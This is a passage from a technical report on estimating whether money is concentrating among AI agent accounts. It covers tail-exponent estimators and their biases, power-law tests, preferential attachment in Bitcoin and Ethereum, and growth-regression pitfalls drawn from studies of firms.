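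The traditional aid is a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every possible k. The analyst looks for a stretch where the line is roughly flat and reads alpha from there. For the ten accounts at date 1, the uncorrected estimate is 1.44 at k = 1, 1.27 at k = 3, 1.20 at k = 5, 1.16 at k = 7 and 1.14 at k = 9. There is no flat stretch, even though the balances follow a regular pattern, with each equal to $120 divided by the account's rank, to the nearest dollar. Much of the slope is small-sample bias. The corrected estimates level off as k rises, from 0.84 at k = 3 to 0.96 at k = 5, 1.00 at k = 7 and 1.01 at k = 9.

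With real data, the line in a Hill plot can wander so much that no value stands out, which statisticians call a "Hill horror plot". *Monte Carlo-Based Tail Exponent Estimator* (Barunik and Vacha, 2012) found that choosing k from a Hill plot was very inaccurate even on simulated data with a known exponent. Some analysts in finance avoid the choice by always using the largest √n or n ÷ 10 observations. With 400 accounts, that would be 20 or 40 observations, and the standard error would be 22% or 16% of alpha.

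Clauset and colleagues automate the choice of threshold with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. For each candidate threshold, they fit alpha to the observations at or above it and measure the gap between the fitted and actual curves, then keep the threshold with the smallest gap. This worked well in their tests when the tail contained about 1,000 observations or more. They deliberately made the tests hard by using a very smooth transition into the tail, so fewer observations might be enough in practice. Still, most groups of agent accounts observable today would fall short of 1,000.

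When a monitor compares dates, the procedure may set a different threshold each time, so alpha can change simply because the estimate covers a different set of accounts. Fixing the rule in advance, for instance by using the richest tenth at both dates, avoids this but introduces some bias if the true tail starts elsewhere.

### Credits, fees and caps

The Hill estimator depends on ratios between balances, so converting every balance from dollars to euros doesn't change the estimate, but adding the same amount to every balance does. If a platform gave each of the ten accounts a $10 sign-up credit, the estimate at date 1 would rise from 1.14 to 1.64. A flat fee of $5 per account would lower it to 0.85, which would look like a large increase in concentration.

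Adding the same small credit to every account shifts all balances but does not change the true tail exponent, because a few dollars are negligible next to very large balances. *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator* (Rácz, Kertész and Eisler, 2018) shows that such a shift still biases estimates from finite samples, including those from the automated procedure of Clauset and colleagues. The paper's method finds the shift that makes the tail straightest on a log-log plot, removes it, and then applies the Hill formula. In simulations with 10,000 observations and true exponents of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, the estimates averaged 1.48, 1.97 and 2.46. They were noisier than ordinary estimates on data with no shift. A monitor that knows the size of the credit can subtract it directly.

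Caps matter more for agents than for most holders, because operators and payment firms often limit what an agent can spend. Stripe's default of $100 a month per provider is one example. Nuyts (2010), in *Inference about the tail of a Distribution. Improvement on the Hill Estimator*, gives a correction for data that exist only between a lower limit L and an upper limit R. In that case, the expected average log ratio is no longer 1 ÷ alpha but

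1 ÷ alpha − ln(R ÷ L) ÷ ((R ÷ L)^alpha − 1)

If alpha is 1 and the upper limit is ten times the threshold, this comes to 0.74, and the ordinary Hill estimator gives 1.34. The correction is to solve the equation for alpha numerically. It applies when accounts above the limit are missing from the data. If they are present but stuck at exactly the limit, the distortion is smaller, and the Hill estimate in the same example would be 1.11.

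Whether a capped tail still behaves like a heavy one depends on how many observations would have exceeded the cap if there were none. In *Understanding Heavy Tails in a Bounded World*, Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010) call the truncation soft if that number shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, in which case totals behave as if the cap did not exist. They call it hard if the number grows without limit, in which case totals follow a bell curve.

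The same cap may therefore have almost no effect on a small platform and a large effect on a big one. If alpha is 1.5 and the cap is 100 times the minimum, one account in 1,000 would exceed the cap. Among 100 accounts, the expected number is 0.1, so the cap will probably not affect any of them. Among 100,000 accounts, the expected number is 100, and the cap removes most of what makes the tail heavy.

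### Tails that appear late

Some distributions follow a Pareto tail only at values so extreme that ordinary samples contain few of them. Stable laws are the best-studied example. The sum of independent draws from a stable law follows a stable law with the same exponent, so these laws are a natural model for totals of many heavy-tailed gains and losses, which might include an agent's trading profit over a year.

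In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron simulated samples of 10,000 from symmetric stable laws. The Hill estimates were close to the true alpha when it was 1 (estimates of 1.0 to 1.1) or 1.5 (1.5 to 1.6), but much too high when it was 1.8 (2.8 to 2.9) or 1.95 (4.4 to 4.6). In the last two cases, an analyst would conclude that the variance was finite, when it is infinite.

The Hill plots in these cases were stable at the wrong values. When the true exponent was 1.8, the plot was flat at about 2.85 between k = 200 and k = 400. The estimate was close to the true value only below k = 50, where most analysts would have dismissed it as noise.

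Barunik and Vacha repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 1,000 simulated series for each of ten exponents from 1.1 to 2. With 1,000 observations per series, they could hardly tell the exponents apart. When they used at most the top 1% of each series, they could not statistically distinguish exponents between 1.2 and 1.6 even with 100,000 observations. They propose comparing the whole pattern of Hill estimates with patterns simulated from known exponents, instead of searching for the right k. That works if the data follow a stable distribution, but an observer of agent accounts has no particular reason to assume they do.

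The figure of 320 tail accounts is therefore a minimum. It holds for an exact Pareto tail with a known threshold, and any departure from those conditions adds error that the formula does not include.

### Regression on ranks

Many economists instead estimate alpha by fitting a straight line. They rank the accounts from largest to smallest and regress the log of the rank on the log of the balance. An account's rank is proportional to the share of accounts with at least its balance, so the slope should be −alpha.

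Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, show that this regression is biased in small samples and that subtracting one half from each rank removes the main part of the bias:

log(rank − ½) = constant − alpha × log(balance)

With plain ranks, the estimate is too low by a proportion of about (ln n)² ÷ (4n). For 50 observations, that is 7.7%, and in simulations with a true alpha of 1 the average estimate was 0.924. Subtracting one half from each rank raised the average to 1.011. Plain ranks therefore make the tail look heavier, while the uncorrected Hill estimator makes it look thinner, so two analysts using these methods on the same accounts could disagree because of the biases alone.

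The more serious fault is that the reported standard error is too small. In the same simulations, the regression software reported an average standard error of 0.024, but the estimates varied with a standard deviation of 0.185. The software calculates the standard error as if the points scattered independently around the line. But each account's rank builds on the rank before it, so neighbouring points move together and always line up smoothly. Gabaix and Ibragimov derive the correct standard error, alpha × √(2 ÷ n).

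A regression line can fit the ten accounts closely and still give a misleading estimate of the tail exponent, alpha. At date 1, regression on plain ranks gives an alpha of 1.00, with a reported standard error below 0.01. Subtracting one half from each rank gives 1.24 at date 1 and 1.13 at date 2, with correct standard errors of about 0.55 and 0.50.

On an exact Pareto tail, the rank regression's standard error is √2 times that of the Hill estimator, so it would need about 640 tail accounts rather than 320 to detect the fall in the exponent from 1.5 to 1.2. Gabaix and Ibragimov attribute the method's popularity to its simplicity and robustness. It is still useful as a check, because a large disagreement between the two estimates suggests that the tail does not closely follow a Pareto distribution.

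Both formulas for the standard error also assume independent observations. In one of Gabaix and Ibragimov's simulations, each value included 80% of the previous one. The plain-rank estimates from 50 observations then averaged 1.37 for a true alpha of 1, and their standard deviation rose from 0.185 to 0.520. Those observations depended on one another over time, whereas agent accounts may be dependent for other reasons, such as running the same model or holding the same token. The Hill estimator is fairly robust to dependence in very large samples, but 50 accounts are too few to rely on this.

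### Power law or lognormal

All of these methods return an exponent even when the tail is not Pareto, so they cannot show whether it is. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logs of the balances follow a bell curve. A lognormal tail can look straight on a log-log plot over a wide range, like a Pareto tail, but its mean and variance are always finite. The two distributions therefore lead to very different forecasts of how large the largest account might become.

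Clauset and colleagues set out a procedure in three steps:

1. Choose the threshold by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and estimate alpha above it.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted model, fit each one afresh, and count how many have a larger distance from their own fit than the real data do. If 10% or fewer do, reject the power law. About 2,500 artificial sets are enough to fix this percentage to within one point.
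3. Compare the likelihood of the data under the power law with their likelihood under a lognormal and other alternatives, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

The last step can be inconclusive, and in small samples it usually should be. When Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 or fewer observations from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, the second step did not, on average, reject the power law for any of them. Passing that step is therefore very weak evidence that the holdings of 100 agent accounts follow a power law.

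They then applied the procedure to 24 data sets that people had described as power laws. A power law was plausible for 17 of them. But the comparison ruled out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of web downloads, which didn't fit a power law either. They found a convincing power law only in the word frequencies of *Moby Dick*.

One of the 24 data sets, the net worth of the 400 richest Americans in 2003, resembles a list of agent balances. The procedure set the threshold at $900 million, which left 302 people in the tail, and estimated a tail exponent of about 1.3. The second step firmly rejected the power law, but the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive. These fortunes are among the most carefully studied in the world, yet 302 of them were only enough to show that neither curve was right, not which was closer.

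Alpha is still useful for monitoring when a power law is rejected. The average log ratio above a fixed threshold still describes how spread out the largest balances are, and a fall in estimated alpha still means they have spread further apart. But extrapolation becomes unreliable, such as using alpha to calculate the share of very large accounts missing from the data.

### How the test decides the verdict

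Network scientists have argued for years over how common power laws are, even though they have far more data than anyone has on agents. The dispute is about the degree of a node, which is the number of links it has. A network is called scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. Scale-free networks are closely tied to preferential attachment, in which new links tend to go to nodes that already have many, a network version of the rich getting richer.

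Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and other fields. Many of these yield several graphs each, so they defined criteria of varying strictness based on how many of a data set's graphs pass each test. Only 4% of the data sets met the strictest criteria, which required more than 50 nodes in the tail, a tail exponent between 1 and 2, a power law that passes the goodness-of-fit test in at least 90% of the graphs, and no better-fitting alternative in at least 95%. The weakest criterion, which 52% met, required only that no alternative fit better in at least half of the graphs.

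Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, object that real processes are too messy to produce pure power laws. They allow the share above x to be x^(−alpha) multiplied by any factor that changes very slowly when x is large, such as a logarithm. They apply three estimators, including Hill's, that provably converge on the right exponent under this looser definition. They count a network as a power law if all three put the tail exponent below 4, a limit they admit is arbitrary. Of the undirected networks they examined, 49% qualified.

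The gap between 4% and 49% arises partly because Voitalov and colleagues used a different and smaller collection of 115 networks, each with more than 1,000 nodes, and accept exponents up to 4, not 2. But the main disagreement is about what should count as a power law. Voitalov and colleagues point out that even the standard model of preferential attachment doesn't generate a pure power law, and that their own estimators tend to do much better on it than the fitting procedure of Clauset and colleagues. A strict test could therefore miss preferential attachment, the mechanism people hope to find.

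No finite sample can show that a tail fails the looser definition. The slowly changing factor can take any shape below any chosen size, so a tail that looks nothing like a power law in the data might become one further out. Voitalov and colleagues therefore conclude that hypothesis tests are impossible under this definition. They recommend running as many sound estimators as possible and checking whether the results agree. Broido and Clauset offer a test that data can fail, but it tests a stricter claim than many users of the term have in mind.

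Small details of a definition can also reverse the result. In *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020) imagine a world in which every network has two layers, one scale-free and one not. Every network then counts as scale-free if the rule requires at least 50% of its layers to be scale-free, but none does if the rule requires more than 50%. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) used another approach, borrowed from physics, which examines how the degree distribution changes in random subsets of a network's nodes, and many of the networks passed.

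Incomplete data complicate the estimate further. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) builds on an earlier finding that part of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free, because removing nodes also removes links from the nodes that remain. A random sample of accounts avoids this problem if the monitor sees each balance in full, because the sample keeps the Pareto form. The problem arises when a holder spreads money over several platforms and the monitor can see only one, since each visible balance is then a fraction of the holder's total.

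A monitor can avoid most of this argument because it needs to detect only whether the tail of agent balances has become heavier, not whether the balances follow a power law. It can do this by applying the same estimators and threshold rule at both dates. However, an estimate of alpha cannot identify the cause. Broido and Clauset note that several mechanisms besides preferential attachment produce power laws, so a low alpha does not show that large accounts are growing faster than small ones, or that they ever did.

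## Whether larger holders grow faster

Comparing the same accounts' balances at two dates directly tests whether large accounts grow faster than small ones, whatever the shape of the distribution. Economists have run this test on firms since the 1950s, and network scientists have developed a version for individual links and payments. The test can work with far fewer accounts than a comparison of tail exponents, but several common errors bias the result upward or downward.

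### The growth regression

Take the natural log of each account's balance at both dates and fit a straight line to the changes:

change in log balance = c + b × (log of starting balance) + noise

Here c is a constant and b is the growth slope, which is zero when growth is proportional. A positive b means that larger accounts are gaining share, and a negative b means that smaller ones are catching up. For the ten-account example, the regression gives a slope of 0.100, matching the value built into the growth rule even though the balances are in whole dollars. Concentration can rise even when the slope is zero, because chance alone can spread balances apart.

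Many studies of firms instead regress log final size on log starting size. The coefficient on starting size is then 1 + b, so it should equal one under proportional growth.

The attachment exponent, a, describes the same process in terms of gains. If the expected gain is proportional to size to the power a, dividing by size shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to size to the power a − 1. For modest growth rates, this gives

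b ≈ (a − 1) × growth rate over the period

So b has the same sign as a − 1 as long as accounts are growing, but its size also depends on how much they grow. If a is 1.5, b is about 0.005 when accounts grow by about 1% between the two dates, and about 0.05 when they grow by about 10%. A monitor should therefore adjust for growth before comparing values of b from periods of different lengths, or from a booming platform and a stagnant one.

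### Measuring attachment from events

Most network studies have only one snapshot and infer preferential attachment from the shape of the degree distribution, as Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013) point out in *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks*. With a record of events, researchers can measure it directly, because the record shows how large each recipient was when a new link or payment arrived.

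Jeong, Néda and Barabási introduced the first widely used method in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*. They take the nodes that exist at some date and track them for a short period, usually a year. Each time one of these nodes gains a link, they record how many links it already had, which gives the average rate at which nodes with a given number of links gain more. The period has to be short because a node's chance of getting the next link depends on how strongly all the other nodes combined attract links, which changes as the network grows.

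Few nodes are very large, so the rates for the largest sizes are noisy. Jeong and colleagues therefore add up the rates from the smallest size to size k. If the rate is proportional to k^a, the running total is proportional to k^(a + 1). The attachment exponent, a, is the slope of the running total on a log-log plot minus one.

They found exponents of 0.95 for citations to physics papers, 1.05 for connections between internet networks, 0.81 for film actors who had worked together and 0.79 for neuroscientists who had written papers together. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the standard model produces a power law when the exponent a is 1, and that the largest nodes are less extreme when a is below 1. When a is above 1, one node eventually links to nearly all the others.

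According to *The transition towards immortality* (2013), the running total works only if random fluctuations average out. The paper applied the method to citations and found a good fit for heavily cited papers but a worse one for papers with few citations. Each point on the curve also includes all the points below it, so the curve looks smooth even when the underlying rates are erratic.

Kondor, Pósfai and colleagues (2014) avoided the need for a short period by using a rank function in *Do the rich get richer?* For each event, the method works as follows:

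1. Choose a trial value of a and raise every holder's current size to that power.
2. Add up the results for all holders smaller than the recipient.
3. Divide by the total for all holders. The result, R, lies between 0 and 1.

The holders can be pictured in order along a stick of length 1, from smallest to largest, each with a segment proportional to size^a. R is an event's position on the stick. If the trial exponent a is right, R is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If a is too low, the large holders' segments are too short and events bunch near 1, while if it is too high, they bunch near 0. The best exponent minimizes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the observed values of R and a uniform distribution. Because the method recalculates the stick for every event, it can pool events from years apart.

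In the ten-account example, account 1's segment at date 1 covers 10% of the stick if a is 0, 34% if a is 1, 59% if a is 1.8 and 65% if a is 2. The account received 58% of the total gain ($31 of $53), so an exponent of about 1.8 matches that share. The growth slope for the same data is only 0.10. The stick has only ten segments here, so R cannot be truly uniform. The method suits systems with many holders of different sizes.

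### Bitcoin and Ethereum

Cryptocurrencies are the largest public test of whether accounts with more money attract more of it. Kondor and colleagues downloaded the full Bitcoin record in May 2013, when it contained 17.4 million transactions and 13,086,528 addresses. An address can send and receive coins, and one person can have any number of addresses. About a million of the addresses in the record held money.

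The study first counted each recipient's links, one for every different address that had paid it. The best-fitting exponent for new links was close to 1, so an address with twice as many past payers was about twice as likely to attract the next new payer.

Kondor and colleagues compared each address's balance at the start and end of each month. Among addresses that gained, the typical gain was proportional to the starting balance raised to the power 0.857. An address with ten times the balance of another therefore typically gained about seven times as much, so its percentage gain was about 28% smaller.

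They then applied the rank function to balances. A payment can be any amount, so they treated each unit received as a separate event and ignored outgoing payments. No single exponent fitted well, but those around 0.8 fitted best. An exponent of 0, which would mean that balance made no difference, fitted much worse.

Kondor and colleagues conclude that the rich get richer in Bitcoin, but this is true only in absolute terms. Both exponents for money are below 1, so larger balances gained more coins but grew by a smaller percentage. The Gini coefficient of balances was still about 0.985, and someone monitoring only that figure might have assumed that larger balances were growing by a larger percentage.

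Treating every unit as an event also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A payment of 1,000 coins counts as 1,000 events, all with the same recipient, although it reflects only one decision.

*The rich still get richer* (Kondor, Bulatovic and colleagues, 2021) repeats the analysis with data up to February 2020, when Bitcoin had 610 million addresses and 501 million transactions. It also covers Ethereum, with 68 million addresses and 629 million transactions. Some Ethereum addresses belong to smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that can receive and hold funds.

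| Type of event | Best-fitting exponent |
|---|---|
| New link in Bitcoin | 1 |
| Repeat payment between the same Bitcoin addresses | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Bitcoin received, by balance | 0.85 |
| Payment to a regular Ethereum address | 1.15, with a poor fit |
| Payment to an Ethereum smart contract | 0.85, or 1 if the sender is a new address |

In Bitcoin, well-connected addresses received more repeat payments than in proportion to their connections, while rich addresses received less money than in proportion to their balances. Counting the payments that each agent receives is therefore a poor substitute for tracking its balance. The best-fitting exponent also changed somewhat from one half-year to the next, so an average over a system's whole life can miss a recent shift.

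Many transactions went to addresses that had never received anything. A power law with a positive exponent gives such an address zero probability of receiving a transaction, so Kondor and colleagues left these transactions out when they judged the fit. The exponent therefore describes only how transactions are divided among existing addresses. If most new money on an agent platform went to new accounts, the largest accounts could lose share even with an exponent above 1.

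Leaving out the age of a node can also bias the exponent. In a citation network, *Estimating the dynamics of kernel-based evolving networks* found an exponent of 0.85 when the model included only the number of past citations, but 1.14 when it also included age. Old papers have many citations but attract fewer new ones than younger papers with the same number, which hides part of the advantage of being well cited. Abandoned agent accounts with large balances could have the same effect.

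### What studies of firms found

Economists have tested proportional growth, known as Gibrat's law, on firms for much longer, with results that vary by country, period and method. In *Entry, Gibrat's Law, Innovation, and the Growth of Firms*, Mansfield (1961) tested three versions of the law on nearly all firms in US steel, oil refining and tyre manufacturing, using ten samples from between 1916 and 1957. The version for all firms, including those that closed, failed in seven of the ten samples. The version for surviving firms failed in four. In regressions that included only firms large enough to operate efficiently, growth was consistent with the law in all ten.

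Later American work mostly found that small firms grew faster. Evans (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age*, used data on 42,339 firms in 100 manufacturing industries from 1976 to 1980. Growth fell with size in 89% of the industries and with age in 76%. Bronwyn Hall's 1987 study of 1,778 publicly traded manufacturers also found that growth fell with size, according to *Gibrat's Law*, a survey of about 60 papers by Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik. They conclude that Gibrat's law is neither generally valid nor systematically false. It fits best among the largest firms and in some service industries.

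Positive slopes are rarer but have occurred. Samuels (1965), in *Size and The Growth of Firms*, found that large firms had begun to grow significantly faster than small ones during the previous decade. Singh and Whittington (1975), in *The Size and Growth of Firms*, followed 1,955 companies on the British stock market from 1948 to 1960. Their coefficient was 1.06 with a standard error of 0.01, so b was 0.06 over the twelve years. Average growth was 6.1% a year in the smallest size class and 8.4% in the largest.

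They caution that large firms may have revalued their assets more often than small ones, which would raise the coefficient without any real growth. The same problem arises with agents if large accounts hold more of a token whose price has risen. The regression will then show faster growth for those accounts even if they have received no new money. Valuing the starting and ending balances at the same prices removes this effect.

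Agent accounts are mostly new, and new firms grow differently from established ones. Lotti, Santarelli and Vivarelli (1999), in *Does Gibrat's Law Hold in the Case of Young, Small Firms?*, tracked Italian manufacturers for six years after their founding in January 1987. In some industries, the smaller firms grew faster just after starting up, but the difference later disappeared. If a monitor mixes new and old accounts, b could therefore rise only because the average account is getting older.

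### Temporary balances and momentum

Suppose a customer pays an agent $500 on Monday and the agent passes most of it to a supplier on Tuesday. If the first snapshot falls on Monday, the account looks large and then appears to shrink. Likewise, an account that happens to be low on Monday later appears to grow. This regression to the mean lowers b.

Let V be the variance of the lasting part of log balances and U the variance of the temporary part. If the temporary parts at the two dates are independent, the regression estimates, on average in large samples,

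(b × V − U) ÷ (V + U)

In the ten-account example, V is 0.49 and b is 0.10. The estimated slope would be zero if U were 0.049, which corresponds to temporary swings of roughly 22% in a typical balance. With swings of about 30%, the estimated slope would be −0.07, even though larger accounts were growing faster.

The same error affected a public debate about jobs. Leonard (1986), in *On the Size Distribution of Employment and Establishments*, criticised the popular claim that small workplaces create a disproportionate share of new jobs, arguing that its proponents confuse regression to the mean with lasting changes in workplace size and with the effects of ageing.

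Averaging each account's balance over a week or more before the test reduces the temporary part. Another remedy uses an earlier balance from the same account. Dividing the covariance between growth and the earlier log balance by the covariance between the starting and earlier log balances recovers b, provided that the temporary swings have died out between the two balances. One study in the survey by Santarelli and colleagues used a simpler method for firms in five Eastern European countries, relating each year's growth to the firm's size one year before that year began.

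Persistent growth has the opposite effect. An account that has been growing quickly for several months is probably larger by now and may still be growing quickly, so the regression counts this persistence as an effect of size. Lotti and colleagues credit Chesher (1979) with showing that ordinary regression remains biased in this case however many firms it includes.

Singh and Whittington tested whether earlier growth explained later growth by adding each firm's growth in 1948–54 to the regression for 1954–60. The estimate of b fell from 0.04 to 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant. Large firms did grow faster, as the first estimate showed, but most of their advantage came from growth that continued from the earlier period. A forecast based on size alone would therefore have been wrong.

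### Accounts that close

Closed accounts have no final balance, and the log of zero is undefined, so the regression drops them. This biases b if small accounts are more likely to close.

In a hypothetical group of twenty accounts, ten start with $10 each and ten with $100 each. Over a month, five of the small accounts double, the other five lose everything and close, and the large ones do not change. The small accounts still hold $100 in total, so neither group has gained share. But the surviving small accounts grew by 100%, so a regression on survivors gives a slope of −0.30.

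Lotti and colleagues found something similar in a study of about 1,250 small firms around Modena, Italy. Proportional growth held in most cases when they included firms that closed, but when they included only survivors, the smaller firms grew faster.

The simplest remedy is to sort accounts into size classes at the start, count each closure as a loss of 100%, and compare how fast the classes grew. Another remedy is a selection model, which estimates how an account's chance of survival depends on its starting size and uses this estimate to correct the growth regression. Evans and Hall used such corrections and still found that small firms grew faster. Evans (1986) reports in *Tests of Alternative Theories of Firm Growth* that the result held under different assumptions about the missing firms.

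Entry and exit can reverse the overall trend. In Singh and Whittington's data, the spread of log sizes increased among continuing firms in 20 of the 21 industries, but entry and exit, taken separately, reduced the spread in 12 industries.

Firms often disappear because another firm buys them, not because they fail. Takeovers caused nearly 80% of the disappearances from the British stock market between 1954 and 1960, according to Singh and Whittington, and the buyer grew by absorbing the other firm. Similarly, many Bitcoin addresses lose their entire balance within a month because users often move unspent coins to a new address for privacy. A monitor should check where a closed account's money went before counting the account as a loss.

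### Counting only gains

The Bitcoin studies measured exponents from increases in balance. These increases show which accounts receive money, but not which end up with more of it, and they can make small accounts appear to grow faster when they do not.

Suppose that monthly growth is pure luck and follows a bell curve that averages zero for everyone, with a standard deviation of 40% for accounts with $100 and 20% for accounts with $1,600. The accounts that gain do so by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, which is $32 for the small accounts and $256 for the large ones. The balance is 16 times as large and the gain is 8 times as large, so the exponent relating gain to balance is 0.75. Yet the expected growth rate is the same at both sizes, because the small accounts' larger percentage gains are offset by larger percentage losses.

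Kondor and colleagues' exponent of 0.857 could contain some of this bias. It shows that among addresses that gained, the percentage gain fell with size, but not that large balances grew more slowly overall. To test that, a monitor has to measure the net change in every balance, including losses.

### Noise that varies with size

Large firms tend to grow more steadily than small ones, partly because a gain in one line of business can offset a loss in another. In Singh and Whittington's data for 1954–60, the standard deviation of annual growth was 12 percentage points in the smallest size class and 6.1 in the largest. Agent accounts may follow the same pattern if the large ones serve many customers and the small ones serve few.

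Unequal noise doesn't bias the estimate of b by itself, but it makes the usual standard error wrong. Evans and Hall used a correction that allows the noise to differ between firms, but it needs a large sample and works poorly when a few accounts dominate the regression. In the ten-account example, the largest account contributes 47% of the squared deviations in log balance. One lucky month that raised its log balance by an extra 0.3 would raise b by 0.09. Refitting the line without the largest account is a useful check. In this example, the slope stays at 0.10.

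Using logs can also make large accounts appear to grow faster when they don't. When growth is noisy, the average change in log balance is lower than the log of average growth by about half the variance of the noise. Suppose small and large accounts have the same expected percentage growth, but the noise in log balance has a standard deviation of 0.6 for the small accounts and 0.3 for the large ones. The average log change is then 0.135 lower for the small accounts. If the large accounts are ten times the size of the small ones, the regression gives a slope of 0.06 even though size gives no advantage. Comparing the percentage growth of each size class's total balance avoids this error.

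### Separate averages for each account

With many months of data, an analyst can give each account its own constant in the regression, called a fixed effect. This allows for lasting differences between accounts, such as a better model or a more generous operator. But the slope then measures whether an account grows more slowly when its balance is above its own average, not whether large accounts grow faster than small ones.

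In a short series, the answer is also biased. A good month raises all of an account's later balances and therefore its average. Compared with that average, the balance just before the good month looks low, so growth seems to follow low balances. If growth is really proportional and the shocks are independent, the average estimate of b across many accounts is

−3 ÷ (T + 1)

where T is the number of monthly changes. With twelve months of changes, that is −0.23, more than enough to hide a true slope of 0.10. Even with five years, the bias is −0.05.

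The simplest solution is to leave out the account constants and use one constant for each month, which allows for good and bad months that affect every account equally. Without account constants, however, the ordinary regression can miss slopes that differ from zero. Santarelli and colleagues describe a study of 443 Japanese manufacturers, which found that the ordinary test often fails to reject proportional growth when it should. The study's own test allowed for differences between firms, and its results suggested that each firm tends to return towards a size of its own. Other tests that follow firms over many years have produced conflicting results. One supported proportional growth among 659 Italian firms, and another rejected it in nearly all of the British industries it covered.

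### How many accounts and months are enough

The standard error of b depends on how noisy growth is and how widely the starting balances are spread:

standard error = noise ÷ √(sum of squared deviations of log starting balance)

Suppose the noise in monthly growth of log balance has a standard deviation of 0.3, so that an account typically ends a month between 26% below and 35% above where it would otherwise have been. The sum of squared deviations for the ten accounts is 4.88, so one month of data gives a standard error of 0.3 ÷ √4.88 = 0.14.

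If the estimate equals the true slope of 0.10, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.37. That range includes both small accounts catching up rapidly and very rapid concentration. A test at the 5% level would detect the slope only about 11% of the time.

For 80% power, the true slope must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, as in the calculation for tail exponents. The variance of the ten log balances is 0.488, so with other accounts spread just as widely, the number needed is

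n = 2.8² × 0.3² ÷ (0.1² × 0.488) ≈ 145

Detecting the same process from its effect on the tail exponent would take about 1,750 accounts at each date if the two snapshots were independent samples. The regression needs far fewer because it compares each account with itself, but this advantage depends heavily on the noise.

| Noise per month | Accounts needed if b is 0.10 | Accounts needed if b is 0.05 |
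|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 36 | 145 |
| 0.30 | 145 | 580 |
| 0.60 | 580 | 2,300 |

The spread of balances matters just as much. If a platform gives nearly every agent the same budget, there are few differences in size to compare. Halving the spread of log balances quadruples the number of accounts needed.

Singh and Whittington's results illustrate the effect of limited statistical power. The slope was positive in 19 of their 21 industries but statistically significant in only three, although it was clearly significant when they combined all 1,955 firms.

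A monitor that cannot find more accounts can collect data for more months. Twelve months of data on the same ten accounts reduce the standard error to 0.3 ÷ √(12 × 4.88), or about 0.04, if the shocks are independent and the spread of balances stays the same. The chance of detecting a slope of 0.10 then rises to about 72%, and reaching 80% takes about 15 months. A group of 22 accounts with the same spread and noise would need about seven months. These figures are for a single test at the end of the period. Testing every month would increase the number of false alarms.

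Independence is a strong assumption. If each account's shock repeated every month, twelve months of data would be no more informative than one, and the standard error would remain at 0.14. A shock that changes all balances by the same percentage doesn't matter, because the monthly constant absorbs it. But if the largest accounts run the same model or hold the same token, their balances may rise together for reasons unrelated to their size.

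Allowing for such links can change the conclusion. The survey by Santarelli and colleagues includes a study of 258 Taiwanese companies in which tests rejected proportional growth in 4 of 18 industries when they treated the firms as independent, and in 12 when they allowed for correlation between them.

Waiting also risks averaging over periods when the slope has opposite signs. Another study in the survey covered 176 British life insurers from 1987 to 1996 and accepted the hypothesis of proportional growth for the full decade. But smaller insurers grew faster until 1990, and larger ones grew faster after that.

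## Luck, skill and owner deposits as other causes of concentration

Agent accounts can become more unequal even if size gives no advantage. Luck alone will cause this, and so will owner deposits, price changes, lasting differences in ability and differences in account age. Any of these can raise the Gini coefficient or the HHI, so a rise in either does not show that large accounts grow faster because they are large.

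### Luck

Suppose 1,000 agents start with $100 each. Every month, each agent's log balance changes by an independent random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, whatever the balance. Growth is proportional, so the growth slope is zero on average.

The variances of independent shocks add up, so after t months the standard deviation of log balances, s, is 0.3 × √t. If the shocks follow a bell curve, so do the log balances, which makes the balances lognormal. The Gini of a lognormal distribution depends only on s:

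Gini = erf(s ÷ 2)

Here erf(x) is the error function, the chance that a bell-curve variable with mean zero and variance ½ falls within x of zero.

| Months | Spread of log balances (s) | Gini | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 5.6% |
| 12 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 9.9% |
| 24 | 1.47 | 0.70 | 19.6% |
| 36 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 29.9% |

After a year, the median account still has about $100, but the luckiest 1% have more than $1,100 each. The HHI has risen from 10 to about 29. If nothing counteracts the shocks, the Gini keeps rising towards 1.

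When accounts already differ in size, luck and the growth slope b both widen the gaps:

new variance of log balances = (1 + b)² × old variance + variance of luck

In the ten-account example, the old variance is 0.49 and the slope b is 0.10, so the slope adds 0.10 to the variance. Monthly luck with a standard deviation of 0.3 would add another 0.09, nearly as much.

A monitor can estimate the effect of luck by repeatedly shuffling the observed growth rates among the accounts and recalculating the Gini each time. For the ten accounts, the shuffled Ginis average about 0.42, the same as at date 1. The actual Gini rose to 0.46 because the largest accounts had the highest growth rates, but shuffling can't show why those accounts grew fastest.

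Luck also concentrates money when agents only trade it among themselves. In yard-sale models, two agents stake part of the poorer one's money on a fair coin toss. *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource* (Bartolucci and Bauermann, 2026) explains that wealth still collects in a few hands because the poorer agent risks a larger fraction of its money. An agent that starts with $10 and stakes 20% of its money each time has $9.60 after one win and one loss, while the same two bets barely change the wealth of an opponent with $100.

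### A small built-in advantage

Bartolucci and Bauermann's own model gives larger agents an advantage. A fixed total is divided among agents that meet in random pairs, and at each meeting the smaller agent pays the larger one:

payment = constant × (larger balance^p − smaller balance^p)

The payment cannot exceed what the smaller agent has, and an agent that reaches zero drops out for good. The exponent p, which the paper calls alpha, sets how strongly the advantage increases with size.

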